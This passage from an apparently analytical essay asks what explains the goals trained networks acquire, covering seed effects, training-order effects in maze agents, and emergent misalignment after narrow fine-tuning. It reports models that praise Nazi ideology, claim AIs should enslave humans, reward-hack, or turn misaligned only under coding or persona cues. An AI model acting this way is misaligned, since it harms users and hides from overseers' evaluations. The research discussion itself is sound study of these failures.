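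In a larger experiment, reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles between cities. Each training group contained cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while the test groups mixed the two. The models had nearly the same loss (prediction error) after the original training, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

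Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders of ten of these models and trained a model with each of the 90 new combinations. A model's original score predicted neither how its starting weights would do with other data orders (r = −0.12) nor how its data order would do with other starting weights (r = 0.02). The best new combination beat both models it came from. Lewontin's objection to dividing credit between interacting causes applies here, since neither the starting weights nor the data order was good or bad by itself. But Yang and Park ran each combination only once, so they present the results as evidence of an interaction, not proof.

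*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on vision models that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. The models started from identical pretrained weights, and the seed changed only how the training examples were batched. In each of the two configurations that generalised best, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images. So the order of the data can make a difference even when the starting weights are the same.

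### What the lucky runs have in common

On Strevens's account, we could explain one agent's preference by starting with its exact seed and weakening this to "one of the seeds that lead to the green channel". But that description amounts to a long list of numbers, and it is cohesive only if the runs have something in common in how they produced the preference.

Yang and Park found a candidate in the models' representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode each city. They trained two models that generalised poorly to match the internal activity of one that generalised well, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from under 10% to 28% in one model and 27% in the other. Training the poor models to match the good model's outputs instead did not produce a similar gain. In another experiment, supplying every city's true coordinates raised accuracy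 from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%.

These interventions explain more than the seed does because they identify something researchers can change directly to change the result. The explanation is still incomplete. Simple summaries of the representations' geometry barely predicted which models would generalise, and Yang and Park don't know which property of a representation makes the difference. They also measured an ability, not a choice between goals. A similar experiment with the maze agents could test whether transferring internal activity from an agent that uses the green channel to one that uses the red changes the second agent's preferences.

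### When the seed stops mattering

With some training data, the random seed has almost no effect on what a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each mix of data. The training questions fitted both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the correct hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

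The models also practised copying sentences. When none of these sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, the models strongly favoured that rule. But when 10% of the copied sentences lacked such a clause, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some settled on the other rule, and others kept switching during training. So the seed was an actual difference-maker for some mixes of data and hardly at all for others. The copying task didn't show which question rule was correct, so its effect is more like a head start in the small model than a set of distinguishing episodes.

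Architecture can also remove the seed's influence. All of Li and colleagues' one-layer models learned the counting rule if training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The counting rule has the shorter description, because the nesting rule adds a condition to it. But only 2% of two-layer models leaned towards counting, and weight decay pushed them further towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network and its training settings. These results make it hard to predict the learned rule from its description length alone, though a measure of simplicity that accounts for the network's depth might do better.

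Larger language models may depend less on their seeds, but the evidence is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. They found highly consistent training across seeds, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models' next-word predictions differ between seeds. The predictions diverged sharply partway through training, then slowly converged again only in larger models.

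Models that make similar predictions on ordinary text can still behave differently where two rules or goals call for different behaviour. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten available versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on facts about invented people and places. They then asked each model which country a person lived in, when it had learned the person's city and the city's country separately. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%, depending on the seed used in the original training. Some of that range may come from two abnormal runs, since *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) notes that seeds 3 and 4 at this size had sudden jumps in loss during training.

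## The order in which goals are trained

The order of training data can be random, as when a seed shuffles the data, or chosen, as when designers train a model on one task and then on another. If a goal from the first task survives training on the second, neither the second task's data nor the simplicity of the goals that fit those data will fully explain what the model pursues.

In an experiment published in May 2026, researchers studied the effect of training order with 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes. Each agent had to reach a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For testing, the researchers added one colour (green)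 and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond), which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They gave every agent a choice between the objects in each pair and recorded how often it reached each object or neither.

The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Each object gets one score, V, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)). An object with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore close to a consistent ranking. Many agents valued several colours and shapes to different degrees, so a ranking describes an agent better than a single learned goal does.

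### Salience, persistence and suppression

Some features affected the agents' later choices more than others, a difference the researchers call salience. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average across all the agents trained on one object, shape mattered more than colour. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.

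Values from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, which the second stage had not rewarded. To check whether this was typical, the researchers compared training sequences that differed in only one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of the first goal.

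If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training suppressed the learning of new features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

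The training records suggest why this happens. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some sequences it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. For example, an agent that goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses.

### Latent policy gradients

The researchers built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It begins with a preference function, which gives each object a value:

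v = φ · S w

Here φ is a list of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The list w contains ten adjustable numbers, which stand in for the 4.8 million weights of the real network. S is the saliency matrix, a table that sets how strongly each adjustable number affects the value of each feature. If there is one object in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v), which is 50% for a value of 0 and 88% for a value of 2.

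The next stage simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal, with a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. The size of the bonus, τ, limits the goal's value, v, because the adjustments stop when v = 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the limit is about 1.43, at which the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

When there is no distractor, every adjustment moves w in the same direction. A completed stage therefore moves w straight to the nearest point at which the goal is worth 1/τ, an operation called projection:

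w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the goal's shortfall, the amount by which its value is below 1/τ. w moves in the direction Sᵀφ, which divides the increase among the features according to their salience. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced. If the new goal already has its full value, the shortfall is zero and w doesn't change.

A distractor changes what training reinforces. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond, training raises the value of crosses and lowers the value of diamonds, but it does less to raise the value of red, which both objects share. This maze is a distinguishing level for "go to red things" and "go to crosses", and an algorithm that selects levels by regret would tend to find it if the agent chased anything red.

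The researchers fitted 57 numbers to all the agents together: the 55 adjustable entries of S, plus τ and a starting value for w. They didn't use the networks' weights.

### Reversing the stages

A simplified example with invented numbers and two features, red and cross, shows how order can matter. Suppose a goal's full value is 2, both features start at 0, and cross is three times as salient as red, so cross receives three-quarters of any increase the two share. One goal is a red patch with no particular shape, and the other is a red cross.

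| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 2 | 0 |
| Red patch, then red cross | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red patch | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent trains on the red patch first, it already values the red cross at 2 when the second stage starts, so it learns nothing about crosses. If it trains on the red cross first, it learns to value crosses at 1.5 and keeps that value through the second stage. Both agents would do well on both training goals. But if blue is worth nothing to them, the agent trained on the patch first would go to a blue cross 50% of the time, and the other agent would do so 82% of the time.

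Real objects in the experiment always had both a colour and a shape. Suppose the goals are a red diamond and a red cross, and the diamond shape is as salient as the colour red.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Training on the diamond first halves the value of crosses and reverses the agent's preference between a blue cross and a blue diamond. When an agent goes to one of the two, it picks the diamond 56% of the time if it trained on the diamond first, and the cross 68% of the time if it trained on the cross first.

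In this simplified version, order would make no difference for a blue diamond and a red cross, because each stage would change only the two features of its own goal. The real agents followed the same pattern, and order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

### How much does order matter?

The researchers compared the full model with a version that ignores the order of the stages and a version that uses only the last stage. In the table, accuracy is how often a version predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer, excluding near-ties. Error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, with zero being a perfect match.

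| Version of the model | Accuracy, fitted to all agents | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 87.1% | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal odds | – | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that ignores order predicted almost as well as the full model. The full model did better in every comparison, but on held-out sequences the difference was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Leaving out interactions between different features raised the error on held-out sequences to 0.179, so those interactions helped prediction far more than order did.

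The agent's final values clearly depend on which goals it trained on, including goals it no longer gets any reward for. This form of path dependence is a problem for anyone who expects the last stage of training to produce the simplest goal that fits that stage's data, whatever came before. The values depend much less on the order of the goals, so these averages give little support to a stronger form of path dependence, in which the same training material produces very different agents when its order changes.

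The averages understate the effect of order in the cases where it matters. One reason is that they include agents trained in one stage, which have no order to change. Another reason is that each of the 12 training objects shares a colour or a shape with only five of the other eleven. A factor's contribution depends on the make-up of the population, as Lewontin warned about shares of variance.

The last column of the table is probably the fairest comparison. The first three versions make the same predictions for one-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give nearly the same settings and leave them differing only in how they treat a second stage. In that column, accounting for order provides about 21% of the full model's improvement over the version that uses only the last stage, compared with 4% on held-out sequences. When the version that ignores order is also fitted to two-stage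 agents, its other settings may partly compensate for ignoring order.

The researchers trained only one agent per sequence, with one seed. An agent's unusual preference could therefore be due to its seed, since changing the seed was enough to reverse preferences in the earlier maze experiments. Averaging over many similar sequences reduces this problem but doesn't show how much of the model's remaining error comes from chance. All the agents also had the same architecture and training algorithm, and none was trained on more than two goals in turn.

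### Is salience simplicity under another name?

In the fitted model, the salience of each training feature was:

| Cross | Ring | Plus | Blue | Red | Diamond | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Description length doesn't seem to explain this ranking. "Blue" should be easier to describe in pixels than "cross", which requires comparing several pixels. "Black" is about as short as "blue", but its salience is only a third as high, probably because the walls are black too, so the colour doesn't help an agent find the goal. Salience therefore depends on a feature's surroundings as well as on the feature itself.

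Ease of learning is a better candidate, because the salience figures work like learning rates in the model, with higher-salience features gaining value faster. However, the researchers inferred salience from the preferences of trained agents, so using salience to explain those same preferences would be circular. The predictions for new training sequences avoid this problem. Timing how long separate groups of agents take to learn each feature would give an independent measure.

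The ranking also reverses the earlier maze result, where agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that preference to colour channels. If colour is simpler than shape in every network and every maze, simplicity can't explain both results.

Several differences between the experiments might explain the reversal. The earlier training object was yellow, which uses two colour channels, while red and blue use one each. The earlier agents saw the maze at 64 × 64 pixels and the later ones at 128 × 128, which may have made shapes clearer. The shapes also differed. The 2026 researchers attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional network they used, which detects local patterns in images, and they cite earlier work that found such a bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier agents also used a convolutional network, though one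 with a different design (IMPALA). Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

A defender of simplicity bias can still plausibly say that shape was simpler for one network and colour for the other. But the ranking of goals by simplicity would then depend on the network and its input, rather than being fixed. To predict a new agent's preferences, the defender would have to measure simplicity separately for each combination of network and input.

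### When salience makes no difference

In the two-feature example, salience affects the final values in one training order but not in the other. If the red patch is trained first, crosses end with a value of 0 however salient they are, because the second stage has no shortfall to correct. If the red cross is trained first, the value of crosses depends directly on their salience. By Woodward's criterion, salience is a cause of that value only in the second case. Strevens's procedure gives the same result. In the first case, we can remove the salience of crosses from the explanation, but we must keep the fact that the agent already had a full value for red.

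The agent that inherited "go right" was a similar case. In the real mazes, the first stage of training only partly suppressed how much the agent valued crosses, but it still made a difference, since agents that skipped that stage valued crosses much more.

In the small model's terms, the first stage gives "go to red things" a head start over "go to crosses". If the second stage has only red crosses, both goals lead to the same behavior in every episode, so more of the same training would do little to remove that head start.

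By Woodward's theory, the latent policy gradients model is a fairly good explanation. It predicts what an agent would have valued after different training, and a version fitted only to one-stage agents made useful predictions for two-stage ones. By Strevens's account, it would rank below a standalone explanation until someone finds out why real training changes preferences in this way. Its ten adjustable numbers summarise behaviour, and nobody has shown that the networks contain anything corresponding to them.

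### Order effects in larger models

Developers usually train language models in several stages. Pretraining on a large body of text comes first, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

There is good evidence that what a model learns in one of these stages can survive the next. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning quickly set those positions, and preference optimisation with two popular datasets hardly changed them. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some methods of preference optimisation did shift the models' positions. The result with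 the popular datasets resembles the mazes with only red crosses, since training that doesn't distinguish an old value from a new one does little to replace the old one.

Persistence can also be hard to see in behaviour. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models and then trained them back until their behaviour scores matched the original model's. They found that these models still gave the first-stage data a higher probability than the original did, and that the difference was generally larger after a longer first stage.

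To show that order matters, researchers have to rearrange the same data, because persistence alone isn't enough evidence. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did this late in the pretraining of a language model with about a billion parameters. They used one block of ordinary web text and one of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They trained some models on the safety text last and others on it first. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

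| Set of harmful requests | Refusals lost, safety text last | Refusals lost, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

These averages over three seeds show a large effect of order. The effect favours the later material, whereas in the mazes an early goal could suppress a later one. The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured how well a behaviour withstood further training, not which of two goals a model preferred. The behaviour also may not amount to a goal of avoiding harm, because in their main experiment, models whose pretraining ended with safety text also refused more harmless requests than models whose pretraining ended with web text.

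The effect of the final text depends on how much training comes before it. In the main experiment, ending with safety text gave an advantage of 9.1 points when that text amounted to about 1% of the earlier training, but only about 0.5 points when it amounted to 0.0125%. Lu and colleagues used the same amount of text in both cases, so that much text would probably have little effect at the end of a very long pretraining run.

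Other reversals of training order have had mixed results. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on two kinds of task in separate blocks, using the same examples in both orders. They predicted that a model would do better on a third kind of task if the more helpful block came last. This was correct for definitions and critiques of research methods. Putting the definitions last raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on questions that combine two pieces of evidence, at three model sizes. Of the four other pairs in their main test, three showed no clear effect and one showed a 5.5-point effect in the opposite direction.

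Siboni and Rostami also trained models on the same examples shuffled together, which the maze experiment did not do. Putting the definitions last beat shuffling by 7.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. It beat putting them first by 9.6 points when the training updates shrank towards the end, and by 15.1 points when the size of the updates stayed constant. The usual practice of shrinking the updates may therefore weaken the influence of whatever the model is trained on last.

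Pretraining results are similarly uneven. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that one way of ordering the data improved accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 9 percentage points on average in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model didn't benefit, and another ordering made some abilities worse.

Most of these experiments measured accuracy or refusals. To test whether order affects a language model's goals, researchers could train models on two goals that share a feature, in each order and mixed together, using several seeds for each arrangement. They could then test the models in situations where the goals call for different behaviour.

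## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, although they studied the models' general character more than their goals. They fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws, and then asked it about unrelated topics. The model often gave harmful answers to those questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A narrow habit and a general tendency to behave badly both fit the training data, so simplicity could determine which one the model learns.

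### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

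The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three controls. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but the users in its data explicitly asked for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. None of the controls became misaligned in the same broad way.

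The effect doesn't require the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate when they put the questions inside a web-programming task. We can therefore delete assistant training from the explanation under Strevens's procedure. The rate is uncertain because misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from further insecure code in that setting.

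Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment depend substantially on the choice of judge and threshold. Comparisons between groups that the same researchers trained and judged in the same way are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

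### The same code, on request

The teaching control tests whether insecure code is enough to produce broad misalignment. The assistant's replies were the same in both datasets, and only the users' messages differed. The request made a difference by Woodward's criterion, because changing it changed the outcome. Strevens's procedure gives the same result. "The model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code" doesn't entail that it became broadly misaligned, so the explanation also has to include the fact that nobody asked for the flaws.

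This result is compatible with the simplicity explanation. If nobody asks for the flaws, "act maliciously" may be the simplest policy that fits the replies. If the user asks for them, "do what the user asks" also fits, and the model already follows that policy. The request changes which policies fit the replies, but not how simple each policy is. The actual difference-maker between the two groups of models is therefore the data. Simplicity might still explain why the models in one group learned a broad policy rather than a narrow one.

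Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent during training is what matters. But their control, in which the user asks for insecure code, doesn't isolate intent. The request also makes the insecure reply much more probable under the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has less to change.

The control models were also less well behaved than they first appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to each question. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. So in GPT-4.1, the request partly affected where misalignment appeared, not just whether it did. GPT-4o hardly showed this pattern,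 with a rate of 0.3%.

### Comparing the broad solution with the narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues provide the best evidence for the simplicity explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

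They found it surprisingly hard to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When one-sixth of the training data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned. General misalignment fell to zero only when they cut the bad advice to one-twelfth of the data, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

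The researchers succeeded in limiting the bad advice to medicine by penalising, during training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce it.

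The researchers compared broad and narrow versions of three kinds of fine-tuning. One added a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The others trained a small or a larger set of extra weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights alone. They measured two properties:

- *Efficiency* is how low the loss on the bad medical advice is for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each change up and down and measured the loss at each size. The broad solutions reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.
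- *Stability* is how well a solution withstands disturbance. The researchers replaced each change x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets how much noise there is. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

They also removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data. The models became broadly misaligned.

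Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't easily produce a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. None produced a model that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Within the range they tested, we can leave the schedule out of the explanation.

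### Do efficiency and stability measure simplicity?

There is a good argument that they do. Suppose we want to describe a fine-tuned model to someone who already has the original. If we use a code that gives small changes short descriptions, based on a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each weight, then a change of size d costs about

d² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

plus a constant. A change that is half as large costs a quarter as much. A solution that tolerates noise is also cheaper to describe, because we can state its numbers less precisely. If we can double the error in each number without doing extra harm, we save one bit per number. The broad solution is therefore simpler in this sense, as a change to a particular model.

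The broad solution had a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one, so training would favour it even if both were equally simple. One reader of Soligo and colleagues' post found this puzzling, since "be malicious" should not produce bad medical advice any better than "be malicious about medicine".

One of the researchers replied that the narrow model may sometimes fail to recognise a question as medical, and that such failures greatly increase the usual loss. Suppose the broad model gives every training answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit each. The narrow model gives 60% when it recognises the subject and 0.1% in the 5% of cases when it doesn't. Its average loss is then higher, at about 1.2 bits, even though it does better in 95% of cases. The reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. He suggested instead that training reaches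 a good version of a simple policy sooner, which would make simplicity a cause of the better fit.

The design of the comparison also favours the broad solution. Ordinary fine-tuning minimised only the loss on the medical data, while the narrow model was trained to minimise that loss plus a penalty, so we should expect ordinary fine-tuning to reach a lower loss on that data whatever the model learned. This does not so easily explain why the narrow model returned to broad misalignment once the penalty was removed, since it could have improved its medical answers without changing the others.

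However, the broad solution had about twice the narrow solution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. It changes the weights less but the behaviour more, so which solution is closer to the original model depends on whether we measure distance in weights or in behaviour.

If models learn the broad solution because it needs a smaller change, restraining fine-tuning more tightly should make them favour it more. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a rough test. It reports that how often a model shows a trait outside the training subject can often be predicted from how often it shows the trait within it. Training fewer weights and using weight decay largely preserved this relationship. When the trait spread less, models had generally also learned it less within the subject, and neither restraint made models markedly favour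 the broad solution. The restraints may have been too mild, but this kind of experiment would show whether the strength of the bias matters, and so far the evidence that it does is weak.

### Changing the instruction

In October 2025, two groups published papers on "inoculation prompting", a method that changes the instructions in the training data but keeps the answers the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to every example, then tested them without that line. The models showed substantially less emergent misalignment but still wrote insecure code.

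Adding a line in training and dropping it for the test could weaken a trait just because the two situations differ. The researchers checked for this with a meaningless trigger and with a line that closely resembled an effective one but left out any mention of errors in the code. Neither prevented misalignment. So the instruction's meaning made the difference, which is good evidence that the intervention meets Woodward's third condition.

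Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They think the teaching control works the same way. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this in experiments on cheating at coding tests, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, the better it tended to work in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

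The prediction failed for one Qwen model without assistant training. None of the instructions made it cheat before fine-tuning, but they still reduced cheating afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found that instructions often failed to bring out emergent misalignment before training. These cases don't refute the surprise explanation, because an instruction might make a behaviour more probable without making it common enough to observe. Researchers should therefore measure the probability of the training answers directly.

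Framing seems to matter in reinforcement learning too. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. Telling the models during training that this was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that the instruction interrupts this association.

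The simplicity explanation can accommodate all of this, but only if it refers to the model's starting point. The model already follows instructions, so the instruction lets it fit the training answers with little change. "Be malicious everywhere" is no shorter with the instruction than without it.

Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training it to prefer popular things had no such effect. The training answers contained nothing harmful, so "have odd tastes" should be a shorter description of the data than "be malicious". Simplicity could explain the result only if the model had learned during pretraining to associate odd tastes closely with malice.

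### Misalignment that depends on a cue

If a policy of constant malice explains emergent misalignment, ordinary helpful conversations in the training data should count against that policy, because a malicious model would answer them badly. These conversations correspond to the small model's distinguishing episodes. Dubiński and colleagues added such conversations to the insecure code and tested the models with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

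| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, normal test | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, normal test | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing even a small share of ordinary conversation into the training data almost eliminated misalignment on the normal test. But with the coding cue, the models still gave harmful answers on many subjects, so they hadn't learned to confine their bad behaviour to insecure code. They seem to have learned something like "be malicious when the conversation looks like programming". That rule is more complicated than constant malice, but probably still simpler, for these models, than misbehaving only by writing insecure code.

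This is roughly what the one-weight claim predicts, since the data ruled out the simplest policy and the models moved to a slightly more complex one. But it fits badly with the difficulty Soligo and colleagues had in confining bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice. One possible reason is that code looks very different from conversation, while medical advice looks much like financial advice, so the condition "only in code" is easier to learn. However, Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes that all had the same form but were poisonous only if they contained fish. These models gave some misaligned answers to questions about the sea but none to normal questions. The groups also used different models, and nobody seems to have varied the cue and the model separately.

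Training on good data afterwards also left some misalignment in place. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations behaved almost perfectly in the normal test, but with the coding cue it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the original model.

Inoculated models also became misaligned when given certain cues. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues told it to be "maximally truth-seeking", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Most of these models rarely called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. Some did so even when told never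 to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied a lot with the random seed.

When we ask why the model became misaligned, we should specify the situation, because an intervention can remove misalignment on one set of questions and leave it on another. A researcher who tested only the normal questions would conclude that the helpful conversations had stopped the model from learning a malicious policy, but they had mainly taught it when to use one.

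### Simplicity relative to a pretrained model

Most of the earlier experiments on simplicity bias began with random weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses this kind of bias, which a network has before it receives any data, and leaves open whether it extends to all short programs. A language model, however, has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. "Be malicious" may be a very short instruction for a model trained on many stories about villains, but it would be extremely long for an untrained network, which has no concept of harm or people.

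We can write K(g | M) for the number of bits needed to specify a behaviour g to someone who already has the model M. Some invented numbers show how much M can matter:

| What the starting model already represents | Bits for "malicious everywhere" | Bits for "insecure code only" | Odds, broad to narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious characters | 3 | 8 | 32 to 1 |
| Malicious characters and careless programmers | 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

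The training data are the same in both rows and fit both behaviours equally well. This resembles Carlsmith's argument that a capable model needs few extra parameters to point at a concept it already has, with the addition that a behaviour that seems narrow to us may need many because the model has no ready concept for it.

Relative simplicity has a price as an explanation. If we use it in the small model, with the narrow behaviour as the intended one, the formula becomes

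L = n·b − [K(narrow | M) − K(broad | M)]

The bracket replaces ΔK − h in the original formula, so simplicity now includes the head start from earlier training. Under this measure, path dependence can no longer be treated as a rival explanation to simplicity. Even the maze agents that kept values from their first stage of training would count as learning the simplest goal relative to that stage.

Tan and colleagues changed what a model learned earlier while keeping the later data fixed. They first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capital letters, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals. During this fine-tuning, the line "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish at keeping the model from learning to use Spanish everywhere. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers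 don't explain why.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar intervention on how widely the effects of fine-tuning spread. It used unrelated web text to train a model to respond more alike under two different opening instructions. When the model was later fine-tuned under one of those instructions, what it learned spread more widely. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows mathematically that fine-tuning depends on the starting point in a very simple kind of network.

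By Woodward's criterion, the pretrained starting point is a cause of how broadly a model generalises, but not the only one. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance between questions. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets had different scores on the same questions, but their scores would have been nearly the same if the starting point alone determined them.

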